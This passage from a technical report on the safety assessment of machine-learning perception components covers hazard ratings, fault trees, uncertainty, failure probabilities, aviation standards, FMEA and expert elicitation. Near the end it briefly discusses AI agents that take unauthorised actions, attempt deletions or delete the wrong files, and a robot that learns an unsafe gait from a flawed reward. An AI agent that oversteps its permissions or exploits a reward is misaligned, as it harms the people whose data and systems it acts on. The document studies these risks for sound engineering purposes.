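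Under ISO 26262, the engineers rated this hazard S2 for severity (severe injuries that people will probably survive), E2 for exposure (low) and C2 for controllability (normally controllable). Together these ratings give QM, which means that ordinary quality management is enough. Under ISO 21448, they rated severity and controllability the same, but exposure doesn't affect whether the hazard needs further examination. Because an injury is possible and avoiding it takes some effort, the engineers have to assess the remaining risk.

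The central claim follows from the standards themselves. A QM rating concerns malfunctions, so it is no evidence that a working perception model is accurate enough. The example gives weaker support. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is above the acceptable limit and do not measure it. The QM rating is also borderline, as these entries from their own rating table for severity S2 show:

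| | C2, normally controllable | C3, difficult to control |
|---|---|---|
| E2, low exposure | QM | A |
| E3, medium exposure | A | B |

A regular commute beside a motorway might justify an exposure rating of E3. Drivers who took their hands off the wheel because the car signalled that they could might need longer to react, which might justify a controllability rating of C3. Either change raises the hazard to level A, and both together raise it to B. The example could therefore equally show a rating that was too low under ISO 26262 or a gap between the standards.

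Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that every AI perception component with a QM rating needs a full ISO 21448 assessment. One hypothetical case isn't enough evidence that a full assessment is always worthwhile, but it does justify an initial check of whether each such component could cause injuries. That check takes little effort and would have caught this hazard.

### Broken parts and poor performance in one tree

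Analyzing broken parts and weak models separately can miss hazards that need both, but a fault tree can include both. Pai's tree for the airfield-sign detector has a basic event for the detector's insufficient performance, but the analysis assumes a working, correctly calibrated camera. The tree in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, includes temporary hardware faults and permanent hardware failures as well as obstacles that the perception software systematically misses. It leaves out all other systematic faults, on the assumption that development to the strict railway safety level SIL-4 has removed them.

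Component fault and deficiency trees give this combination a standard form. Each component has its own small tree, with connections through which failures pass from one component to the next. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a set of 2023 Siemens conference slides by Zeller, defines a "deficiency" as an insufficiency together with its triggering condition. The patent *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024) describes the structure. An OR gate joins internal failures and deficiencies, and an AND gate joins the result to a mitigation, because the error gets through only if the mitigation does not stop it. The patent calls a misread stop sign a deficiency and "not a failure of the system itself". In the terms used here, the misreading is a failure if it leaves the component, and the deficiency is its cause.

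The probabilities in this example are invented and apply per pedestrian. The camera can break, or low sun can make the network miss the pedestrian, as in the earlier calculation. A self-test catches 99% of camera failures, and a comparison with radar catches 90% of the network's misses.

| Event | Probability | Chance that the check misses it | Probability of an uncaught failure |
|---|---|---|---|
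| Camera has failed | 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Low sun (0.01) and the network misses the pedestrian (0.02) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Either | | | about 2.01 × 10⁻⁵ |

Making the camera fail a tenth as often would reduce the total only to about 2.001 × 10⁻⁵, while halving the network's misses in low sun would nearly halve it. The self-test doesn't catch those misses, because the camera is working normally, so an analyst who applied the test's 99% success rate to both events would get a total about ten times too low.

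Zeller applied the method to a small rover that brakes for obstacles it detects with ultrasonic sensors and a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Zeller looked for the smallest combinations of failures and deficiencies that could cause each of two hazards, collisions and unintended stops. The analysis showed where a mitigation was missing and required no probabilities.

The numerical version is less mature. According to the patent, analysts can assign probabilities to deficiencies and calculate the hazard's probability with the usual fault-tree methods. The arithmetic is indeed the same, but Zeller concedes that there was not yet a way to quantify deficiencies. According to the slides, merging an insufficiency and its triggering condition into one event may also not always be right. Keeping them separate helps in the example above, because low sun can be ten times as common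 in another place while the network stays the same.

Triggering conditions also overlap. Low sun may be much worse on a wet road, and a simple tree cannot easily represent this interaction. Zeller suggests Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it. A cause can then make an error more likely without always producing it. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) develops this approach. *SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (2025) argues that both fault trees and Bayesian networks have difficulty with the interrelated conditions that affect perception, and proposes a method based on fuzzy logic, which allows a condition to be partly true. However, more detailed diagrams require estimating more numbers, and there is little data on conditions that rarely occur together.

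### Noise and missing knowledge

More data can make some errors less frequent but not others. *Aleatory uncertainty* comes from randomness in the data, which EASA attributes to sensor noise, data collection errors and unreliable labels. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from missing knowledge. EASA attributes it to training data that do not adequately cover the operational design domain, or to developers not defining that domain well enough.

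Suppose a detector misclassifies 1.2% of distant objects. It misclassifies 0.4% because the camera image contains too little detail to distinguish a person from a signpost, and the other 0.8% because the model trained on too few similar scenes. If each fourfold increase in relevant training images halved the second kind of error, the total would fall to 0.8% after one increase and 0.6% after two. No number of images from the same camera would bring it below 0.4%. To meet a safety target of 0.3%, the developers would need a sharper camera, another sensor or a shorter working range.

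The extra images also have to come from the conditions in which the errors occur. A million more photographs taken at noon would do little to reduce errors at dusk. If the developers never realised that the system would operate at dusk, they would not know to collect images taken then.

EASA asks applicants to list each source of uncertainty and classify it as aleatory or epistemic. Applicants must reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as practical and assess how what remains affects the whole system. Any numbers in the safety assessment must include a cautious allowance for it. For epistemic uncertainty, EASA relies mainly on "learning assurance", its requirements for how developers collect data, train the model and test it. This resembles how conventional software is treated. EASA also accounts for some epistemic uncertainty numerically, by asking for safety margins to cover the difference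 between a model's errors on its training data and on new inputs.

It is not always obvious whether a source of error is aleatory or epistemic. Unreliable labels count as aleatory, yet developers can correct many of them by having experts check the images again. Camera noise is irreducible only while developers keep the same camera. The runway network that Paul and colleagues tested was much less accurate at night. The extra error would be epistemic if the network was trained on too few night images, and aleatory if dark images lack detail, but developers can't tell which from the error figures alone. They could add night images, retrain the network and test it again. If the night error hardly changed, they would have reason to look at the camera and lighting before paying for more data.

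## Whether a learned component has a probability of failure

Suppose a detector misses 1 in 50 pedestrians in low sun. If its developers have frozen its parameters, it gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. Given the same images again, it would miss the same pedestrians, so chance plays no part in any single answer. Engineers have argued for decades about whether such a component can have a probability of failure, first over conventional software and now over trained models.

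### Where the chance comes from

The standard answer is that the chance lies in the inputs. Nobody knows which image the camera will deliver next, so nobody knows when one that the model gets wrong will arrive. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, define the failure probability of a program in this way, which amounts to the following formula:

P(failure) = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × w(x)

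P(x) is the chance that x is the next input in actual use, and w(x) is 1 if the component's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The values of P(x) together form the operational profile. Burton's sum over conditions, such as low sun, becomes this formula if each condition contains only one input.

Suppose the airfield-sign detector could receive only four images, and that two airports differ in how often each image occurs. The figures are invented.

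| Image of a no-entry sign | Detector's answer | w(x) | P(x) at airport A | P(x) at airport B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | Sign | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Rain | Sign | 0 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Low sun behind the sign | No sign | 1 | 0.029 | 0.05 |
| Snow on the sign | No sign | 1 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

The same detector has a failure probability of 0.029 + 0.001 = 0.03 at airport A and 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 at airport B. A test set containing each image once would give 0.5, which is wrong for both airports. The failure probability depends on both the model and its operational profile, so a figure for the model alone is incomplete.

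The profile also affects which improvement reduces the failure probability most. Teaching the detector to recognise the snow-covered sign would reduce it from 0.15 to 0.05 at airport B, but only from 0.03 to 0.029 at airport A.

If each input is an independent draw from the same profile, and p is the failure probability, the chance that the first failure comes on the kth input is

(1 − p)^(k−1) × p

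The average wait for a wrong answer is 1/p inputs, or about 33 signs at airport A and 7 at airport B. The component does not age under this model, so after 1,000 correct answers, the next one is as likely to be wrong as the first was. But independence is a strong assumption for camera images, because snow that covers one sign has probably covered the next one too.

Machine-learning researchers call almost the same quantity "generalisation error". Delseny and colleagues define it as a model's average loss over new inputs, where the loss is a score for how bad each answer is. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the generalisation error equals the sum above. For a safety analysis, however, "wrong" has to mean a particular failure mode, so missed signs and false alarms need separate sums. An estimated position that is a centimetre off adds to a model's average error without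 being a failure.

Sometimes w(x) has to lie strictly between 0 and 1. A very dark image could show either a person or a signpost, so no fixed answer is always right, and w(x) is the share of occasions on which the model's answer is wrong. Language models often generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a correct answer one time and an incorrect one the next, and w(x) is the chance of an incorrect answer. The rest of the formula stays the same.

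Delseny and colleagues argue that trained models are random by nature, and that software standards do not fit them because those standards cover only systematic errors. Training is random, since a second run on a different sample of images could produce a model with different mistakes. But once developers freeze a model, every copy makes the same mistakes, and only the inputs vary.

The profile also matters when engineers convert the result to failures per hour. In an example from the same white paper, a pedestrian detector fails on 1 in 1,000 obstacles. That gives 0.06 failures per hour in a city with one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 in the countryside with one obstacle an hour. This factor of 60 assumes that city and country obstacles are equally hard to recognise, which the four-image example gives good reason to doubt.

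### When the number can be trusted

The formula defines a failure probability for any component with a stable profile. Estimating that probability from past operation is harder, and Ladkin and Littlewood list strict conditions for it. Successive trials have to be independent, the failure probability has to stay constant, somebody has to notice and record every failure, and the future operational profile has to be identical to the past one.

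They illustrate the last condition with a maintenance mode. Some programs enter this mode and stop performing their normal function when they receive a particular combination of inputs. Records of normal operation may never contain that combination. If a new customer's equipment sends it once in every 1,000 demands, the failure probability rises by about 1 in 1,000, even though the old and new profiles look almost the same.

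Software can also depend on an input that nobody recognized as one. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning in any way. When the assessors jammed the satellite signals, the software soon stopped working properly. Years of records from places with good reception would not have revealed this weakness.

A program with memory of earlier inputs can give different answers to the same input, so w(x) is no longer fixed. Ladkin and Littlewood solve this by treating everything the program receives between one reset and the next as a single input. For the airfield-sign system, which counts detections over twelve images, one input would then be the whole approach to a sign, and for a language model it could be a whole conversation.

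This works well when resets are frequent. But an operating system may run for months between resets, and no two runs will have the same sequence of inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood doubt that anyone could show that such a system's future inputs will match its past ones. They say that exactly the same inputs would have to recur, which is more than sampling theory requires. A sample of voters can support a forecast about people who were not in it, as long as both come from the same population. An engineer still has to show that the old and new inputs come from the same population, which is hard for a car on public roads.

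Some inputs may have no stable frequency. In *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (2025), which covers only hardware, Schäbe agrees that systematic failures often look random because random events trigger them, but argues that probability stops applying when a hacker attacks a system. The same reasoning applies to a trained model. If an attacker has found an image that the model gets wrong and can show it to the camera at will, the attacker chooses P(x) for that image.

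### The argument that software has no failure rate

DO-178C, the guidance for conventional airborne software, warns that developing a program to an assurance level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". It gives no guidance on mathematical models of software reliability because the committee that wrote it found none whose results were worth relying on. Daniels and Tudor (2022) defend this approach in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, arguing that an honest figure for software reliability would be either 1 or 0.

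Their examples show that a good record can mislead. One program adds 1 to a counter on each run. It works 65,535 times, then fails on the next run because the counter returns to zero. Another cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run without failure for 35,040 hours, through the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day.

In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replied that neither example meets the conditions for using the statistics. The runs of the first program are not independent, because each one leaves the counter higher for the next. An analyst would have to reset the counter before each trial or treat its value as part of the input. In the second example the date is an input, and a record that includes no 29 February gives no evidence of how the program behaves on that date.

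Ladkin's example is a device with one input line that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. If the signal on that line stays high for a set time, the device must send a shutdown command. It then clears its memory completely, so each demand starts from the same state. The industry also has decades of experience with the conditions in which these devices work. According to Ladkin, British nuclear regulations require a statistical evaluation of such systems.

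The two sides partly agree. Daniels and Tudor accept that the statistics might suit a simple safety interlock with no memory. Ladkin agrees that engineers cannot just take a required number of failure-free hours from a standard and apply it to their own software. They disagree mostly about how often real software meets the conditions. A frozen image classifier meets one of them better than most programs do, because it carries nothing over from one image to the next. But it has far more possible inputs than a device with one signal line, and nobody knows their frequencies nearly as well.

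Daniels and Tudor's best evidence for relying on assurance levels is the safety record of airliners. More than 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote. In nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178C and its predecessor, nobody had blamed the loss of an airliner in passenger service on software that failed to meet its requirements. Where software did contribute to accidents, the requirements were at fault. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway in Warsaw in 1993, for example, the software had delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear legs carried weight, as its requirements specified.

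This record strongly supports the development process, although the argument is itself statistical, since it rests on a count of accidents over many flights. It gives much weaker support for applying the process to trained models, because they have no complete written requirements for reviewers to check them against. Daniels and Tudor also recommend mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, but this too requires complete written requirements.

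Developers of a conventional program can aim for no errors and normally fix any they find, whereas developers of an image classifier usually release it knowing that it gets some test images wrong, because there are few enough of them. If reliability could only be 1 or 0, nearly every such classifier would score 0, even good ones.

### Probability as a degree of belief

So far, "probability" has meant how often something happens in the long run. It can also mean how strongly a person should expect something, given the evidence they have. Delseny and colleagues think this second meaning suits safety analysis better, because the events that matter most are too rare to count. Analysts should state which meaning they are using.

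Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a sign detector misses 1 sign in 10,000. The assessor also sees a 10% chance that the test images were too easy and that the true figure is 1 in 100. The assessor's probability that the detector will miss the next sign is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

More than 90% of this probability comes from doubt about the test images. If checking the images removed that doubt, the probability would fall to 0.0001, even though the detector hadn't changed.

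The approach is attractive mainly because it lets an assessor combine test results with other evidence, such as a review of how the developers collected their data. Daniels and Tudor describe a related proposal by Littlewood for conventional software, in which an assessor estimates the probability that a program is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no faults. This estimate is reasonable for a short program with a mathematical proof, but it is of little use for a network with known mistakes.

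A degree of belief can also mislead later calculations if it is treated as an ordinary failure rate. Using 0.00109 that way gives about a 66% chance of at least one miss in 1,000 independent signs, but the assessor's beliefs imply about 19%. Multiplying single-demand probabilities ignores the difference between the two possible detectors. The assessor thinks the detector is probably the good one, which has a 10% chance of a miss over 1,000 signs, but if it is the bad one it will almost certainly miss some.

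Two assessors can reach different probabilities from the same evidence, and a regulator cannot tell from the numbers alone who is right. Publishing the assumptions lets others challenge the assumed 10% as well as the final figure, which makes the judgement easier to check but does not make the 10% a measurement.

### Assuming that the failure will happen

If nobody can justify a probability of failure, engineers can assume that the failure will occur and design the rest of the system accordingly. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software published in 2006, has since its 2015 amendment required manufacturers to assume a software failure probability of 1 when they classify their software by risk. The resulting class, from A to C, determines how much development work and documentation the software needs.

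Suppose the software in an infusion pump could order an overdose. The manufacturer has to assume that it will, however careful the programmers were, and ask what would happen to the patient. It can count protection outside the software, such as a mechanical valve that limits the flow. If the valve fails on 1 dose in 10,000, the estimated chance of an overdose is also 1 in 10,000 per dose.

This keeps an unsupported number out of the calculation and encourages manufacturers to add independent protection. But the result can be far too pessimistic. If the software gives a wrong order once in 1,000 doses, and the two failures are independent, the true chance of an overdose is 1 in 10 million.

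The assumption also hides the difference between good and bad models. A program that misses 1 tumour in 10 and a program that misses 1 in 1,000 both get a failure probability of 1. This may not matter much for a conventional program, because the manufacturer intends to remove every error it finds, but a trained model's error rate is often the main thing a hospital needs to know. A manufacturer can still measure that rate and report it separately, since the assumption applies only to the classification.

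Setting the software's failure probability to 1 can make an analyst overestimate how well people catch its errors. Nurses would learn to check each dose if a pump gave wrong orders every day, but if it gives one a year, they may have stopped checking by the time it happens. The analyst should therefore still estimate how well nurses catch rare errors.

### How standards differ between industries

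Standards bodies have adopted several of these positions, sometimes within the same industry.

| Field | Document | Treatment of software or model failure |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional airborne software | DO-178C | Assurance levels, with no failure rates |
| Learned components in aviation | EASA's concept paper | Cautious estimates as part of the safety assessment |
| Industrial safety systems | IEC 61508 | Reliability targets for whole safety functions |
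| Medical device software | IEC 62304 | Probability of 1 when classifying risk |
| AI in safety systems generally | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance without requirements |
| AI in road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the AI, supported by a structured argument |

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems and the model for many others. It requires each safety function to have a target for how often it may fail. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that software involved in the function inherits a share of this target, but the standard does not require anyone to show that the software meets it. Instead, the standard recommends development methods according to how strict the target is, including statistical testing, which Daniels and Tudor note is "highly recommended" for final validation of software at the strictest level.

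ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, extends the discussion to AI. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, but Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts and other outsiders may still treat such documents as a guide to good practice. Ladkin also observes that the methods in IEC 61508 do not cover software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Statistical evaluation could in theory be used instead, but it remains controversial for safety software.

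Ladkin sees a more basic limitation in the report, which describes an AI system as a model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it. That description fits a system that answers questions, but not the neural network NASA used to help control a modified F-15 fighter, which was part of the controller itself. ISO and IEC began work on a successor to the report, TS 22440, which is meant to contain requirements.

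ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It covers inadequate outputs from AI components as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors, so it draws on both of the older road-vehicle standards. Developers set safety requirements for the AI and then argue from evidence that the vehicle is safe. That evidence can include a measured error rate, which need not be used as a failure rate in a fault tree.

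### The dispute in aviation

The conflict is sharpest in aviation, where guidance for conventional software rejects failure rates but regulators are asking for performance figures for trained models. In 2019, SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee to write a machine learning standard, known as both ARP6983 and ED-324.

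In August 2023, Pai wrote to a mailing list for safety engineers (*Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*) that the committee was divided over whether a trained model has failure modes and failure rates. The disagreement followed the same lines as the older one about conventional software. Pai added that EASA's draft guidance accepted both for trained models, which seemed to contradict the agency's position that software has neither.

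Pai has a point in theory, because the input-weighted formula works the same way for a conventional program and a trained model. But there is a practical reason to treat them differently. Known errors in a conventional program are defects to correct, and nobody has a good way to count the unknown ones. A trained model has an error rate that its developers have measured and accepted, and it would be odd to leave that out of a safety assessment. EASA gives a step-by-step method for deriving a failure probability from such measurements.

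By August 2025, the committee's draft leaned towards the conventional view of software. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of SAE International and EUROCAE slides on the seventh draft, describes a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". It treats only failures of the supporting hardware, such as sensors and memory, as random.

The same slides describe the approach as "performance-based" and refer to thresholds and the acceptance of errors, which softens the position considerably. If the requirement is to recognise at least 99.9% of signs, a model that misses 1 in 2,000 is "correct". The developers then avoid assigning the model a failure rate only by putting an error rate into its requirements. Anyone assessing the whole aircraft still needs to know what happens when the model misses a sign.

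The committee limited the draft to assurance level C and below, which excludes components whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) reports that the committee's members could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. EASA has set the same limit for the first applications it will accept. The limit makes the dispute less urgent because it keeps trained models out of the functions with the strictest safety targets.

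According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for several measurable properties, including the model's expected error and the level of confidence in its output, and show that the deployed model meets them. Expected error is close to the input-weighted failure probability, so requiring it would bring the statistical question back even if the standard avoids the term "failure rate".

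The FAA has worked through one low-risk case with Collins Aerospace, whose small neural network suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D, and the pilot makes the decision. Collins described the network, its training data and the conditions for its use, and supplied test results as evidence of its accuracy. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how the company could show compliance with existing rules.

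EASA is also developing its own rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems. EASA published *Proposed Issue 03* of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026) and accepted comments until 12 August. This issue adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and covers operations with no human user present.

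The joint standard is late. The first SAE ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In its annual report that month, EUROCAE (2026) listed ED-324 as still under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still calls the document a draft, so the wording on correct and incorrect models is not yet final. The committee next meets on 7 December, and its worked examples of how to apply the standard are due in mid-2027.

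## Occurrence ratings and expert judgement

A team that has just trained its first pedestrian detector has no service records to count failures from, but it still has to fill in the occurrence column of its FMEA table. According to the German car industry association's guide, VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), which also covers AI models, there are no reliable failure probabilities for software, so analysts usually can't estimate its risk numerically. Instead, they choose a rating on a scale or ask experts for a probability.

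### What an occurrence rating means

In manufacturing, an occurrence rating usually stands for a defect count. Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* links its ratings to defects per million opportunities and gives the top rating to failures in 1 of every 2 or 3 opportunities. O'Reilly's *Appendix 9*, from a book on process improvement, lets each team define its own levels and suggests a scale on which 5 means "half the time" and 10 means "always". A failure that happens half the time would therefore get the top rating on the first scale and a 5 on the second. Fléchon (2017) warns in *Carrying out a product FMEA* that such ratings "have only a relative value".

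Teams also have to settle disagreements. The Mississippi guide requires full consensus for large disagreements but allows averaging for smaller ones, so if one person says 2 and another says 6, the team can record 4. Suppose a rating of 2 means 1 failure in 150,000, 4 means 1 in 2,000 and 6 means 1 in 80. The average of the two people's frequencies is then about 1 in 160, roughly twelve times the frequency that a rating of 4 represents. A reader who sees only the 4 also can't tell that the two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000.

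### An FMEA of the development process

In April 2025, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland presented *Introducing The ML FMEA*, which adapts the method to machine learning. They analyse the process that produces a model rather than the finished model, much as manufacturers analyse their production lines. They reason that a good process should produce a good model.

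They divide development into eleven steps. The first five are requesting, collecting, importing, validating and preprocessing the data. The next five are training, tuning, analysing, deploying and validating the model, and the last is analysing feedback from its use. For each step, a template lists what can go wrong, possible causes and a practice that might help. For example, if data collection takes too long, the model may learn from images of the wrong season. These rows come from the preprocessing step:

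| Guide word | Failure mode | Cause | Recommended practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Insufficient data preprocessing | Poor handling of missing values, which can introduce bias | Standardise data cleaning |
| Incorrect | Insufficient data preprocessing | Incorrect scaling, which can distort relationships in the data | Automate feature engineering |
| Too little | Insufficient data preprocessing | Inadequate feature engineering, which can make the model perform worse | Document all transformations |

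Feature engineering means choosing or calculating the quantities the model receives as input. The three rows work well as a checklist, but they all have the same failure mode, which doesn't indicate whether the finished model will miss pedestrians or report ones that aren't there. Some of the practices also fit their causes poorly. For example, documenting transformations helps developers trace a mistake later, but it doesn't add a missing feature.

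Each team using the template assigns its own severity, occurrence and detection ratings and multiplies them in the usual way. At Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, a public presentation in 2025, the method's developers said that the product of the ratings lets a team compare the estimated risks of two defects. It does not replace a hazard analysis or determine how rigorous the development work must be. They also said the method could help when a model performs badly in some condition and the team collects more images, although the existing images are adequate and the labels are systematically wrong. Going through the steps one by one gives the team a chance to notice the labeling problem.

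*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) extends the method and illustrates the additions with applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. A new "Step Zero" defines the problem and analyses hazards for the whole system, which gives the severity ratings a firmer basis. A new Step 5 covers how to construct "ground truth" (the labels treated as correct answers) and reward signals (the scores from which a model learns by trial and error). Rewards can be wrong, as labels can. For example, a robot rewarded only for walking fast might learn a gait that makes it fall on wet floors.

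The 2026 paper also introduces severity, occurrence and detection criteria designed for machine learning, because the traditional ones proved ambiguous when teams applied them to model development. Occurrence, for example, could be ambiguous because it depends on the unit counted. If 1 label in 10,000 is wrong and all the wrong labels are in one of 20 batches, the error occurs in 1 of 10,000 labels, 1 of 20 batches, or 1 of 1 data sets. Common criteria can lead two teams to choose the same unit and the same rating, but checking whether that rating matches how often the model fails in use requires data from use.

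### Equal scores, unequal risks

Multiplying the ratings creates another problem, which these two invented rows for a car's perception system illustrate:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a pedestrian, who dies | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 |
| The display shows a nearby car in the wrong colour | 2 | 10 | 6 | 120 |

Suppose that an occurrence rating of 2 means 1 trip in 100,000 and a rating of 10 means every second trip. A detection rating of 6 means that existing checks miss half of the failures. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million and a wrong colour as a loss of $1, the expected loss per trip is

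missed pedestrian: 1/100,000 × 1/2 × $10,000,000 = $50

wrong colour: 1/2 × 1/2 × $1 = $0.25

The first risk is 200 times the second, although the scores are equal. The ratings rank the failures but don't measure how far apart they are. In this example, the step from 2 to 10 represents a 10-million-fold increase in severity but only a 50,000-fold increase in frequency, and multiplying the ratings treats both as fivefold increases.

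The 2019 handbook by AIAG and VDA replaced the product of the ratings with a table that assigns high, medium or low priority to each combination of ratings and gives severity the most weight. This avoids the faulty arithmetic, but the table still depends on the occurrence rating.

A single severity rating can also mislead when the same failure can have very different consequences. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. They approximate the risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations. Suppose an agent takes an unauthorised action in 1 of 1,000 tasks, and undoing the action costs $10 in 99% of cases and $100,000 in the rest. The average cost is about $1,010 per violation, or $1.01 per task, whereas an analyst who rated only the typical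 case would estimate 1 cent per task.

### From a mistake in development to a failure in use

The ML FMEA is meant to fit into a larger analysis, in which severity ratings pass down from the system to the development steps and occurrence ratings pass back up. Passing occurrence ratings up is difficult because a development mistake and the resulting failure on the road occur at different rates, and those rates are measured in different units.

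Suppose there is a 5% chance that a company's labelling instructions wrongly tell staff to skip people on electric scooters. If they do, the detector will miss 40% of scooter riders, who make up 1 in 500 of the people the car encounters. The mistake then causes 8 misses per 10,000 people in every car that uses the model. If the instructions are correct, no car has these misses. The 5% is the probability that the project contains the mistake, not the rate of any failure on the road. Random slips might affect 2% of the labels and do much less damage, so a team that rated occurrence by counting wrong labels could give the less harmful problem the higher rating.

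One remedy is FMEA-MSR ("monitoring and system response"), a version of FMEA that VDA describes, in which analysts rate how often a malfunction occurs in customers' use and how well the system detects and handles it. The analysts still need information about that use, and VDA cautions that the method covers only known operating states.

Pan and colleagues also start from the working system. In their table, excessive permissions are a possible cause of an agent's unsafe actions, attempts to delete data are a warning sign, and an independent check on each action limits the damage. The table gives no occurrence ratings. Pan and colleagues explain that published incidents can't supply them because the total number of tasks is unknown. Twelve reports of agents deleting the wrong files could come from 10,000 tasks or 10 billion. The reports can still help an analyst fill in the causes.

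### Why accuracy is not a hazard rate

Ranjith (2026), in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, suggests basing the occurrence score partly on a model's validation data, so that 94% accuracy becomes a failure rate of about 6%. This figure can greatly overestimate or underestimate how often patients are in danger.

Suppose two programs look for tumours in scans of 100 patients, 6 of whom have one. The first program never reports a tumour, so it is right about the 94 healthy patients and its accuracy is 94%, but it misses all six patients who need treatment. The second finds all six tumours and raises false alarms for six healthy patients, so its accuracy is also 94%. If the hazard is a missed tumour, its rate among patients with tumours is 100% for the first program and zero for the second.

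The number of patients who go untreated also depends on how many of the program's misses a doctor catches. Accuracy can change after release. Ranjith describes a model whose accuracy falls from 94% to 87% within six months without triggering an alert, which more than doubles its error rate, from 6% to 13%. He recommends taking real-world performance into account and tracking sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the program detects. Sensitivity is a much better starting point than overall accuracy for estimating the occurrence of missed tumours.

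### Asking experts for a probability

An analyst with no suitable test results can ask experts to estimate the failure rate. A single number makes a guess look more certain than it is, so structured elicitation asks for ranges. In Roger Cooke's "classical model", each expert gives a low, middle and high value for every quantity. The expert sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the low value, a 5% chance that it is above the high value, and an even chance that it is above or below the middle value.

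The experts also answer questions to which the organiser already knows the answers, such as how many of 10,000 labels an audit found to be wrong. These answers show whether an expert's ranges are realistic. Here are the results for two imaginary experts on 20 such questions:

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Between low and middle | 9 | 10 | 5 |
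| Between middle and high | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Above the high value | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Half of the true answers fell outside Expert B's ranges, which should have contained 90% of them. Cooke's method measures the mismatch as

2N × sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s/p)

Here N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in an interval, and p is the expected share. The result is 0.2 for Expert A and 20.8 for Expert B. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as A about 97% of the time, and at least as badly as B only about once in 9,000 times. These probabilities are the experts' calibration scores. The method also rewards narrow ranges, since anyone could avoid mistakes by answering "between 0 and 1" every time. Experts with better combined scores get more weight in the final estimate, so B would have almost no influence.

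The combined estimate also depends on how analysts average the experts' estimates. If one expert expects 1 failure in 10,000 and another expects 1 in 100, the ordinary average is about 1 in 200, while the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1 in 1,000. An analyst should choose the method before seeing the estimates, so that nobody can pick the more convenient answer.

Scoring experts on questions with known answers only helps if those questions resemble the unknown one. Someone who can predict the results of label audits may have little idea how often a detector will miss people on a wet road at dusk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that elicitation takes a lot of time, is vulnerable to cognitive biases and needs an experienced facilitator. It also depends on other evidence, because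 experts struggle to give informed answers without any data to calibrate on.

Expert estimates of AI failure rates have no established record of accuracy, and Jackson and colleagues list the validation of risk models among the field's open problems. Companies could start to build one by writing down their experts' estimates before each release and comparing them with the failures that follow. But experts who estimate accurately for one model might not do so for the next if it fails in different ways.

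### Estimates for general-purpose AI

A general-purpose model has no single function to analyse, and its developers can't list everything people will use it for. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapted a method that the nuclear and aerospace industries use to trace the sequences of events that lead to accidents and calculate their probabilities. Those industries often combine the known failure rates of parts, but a large neural network doesn't divide into such parts. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to place each likelihood and severity in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude.

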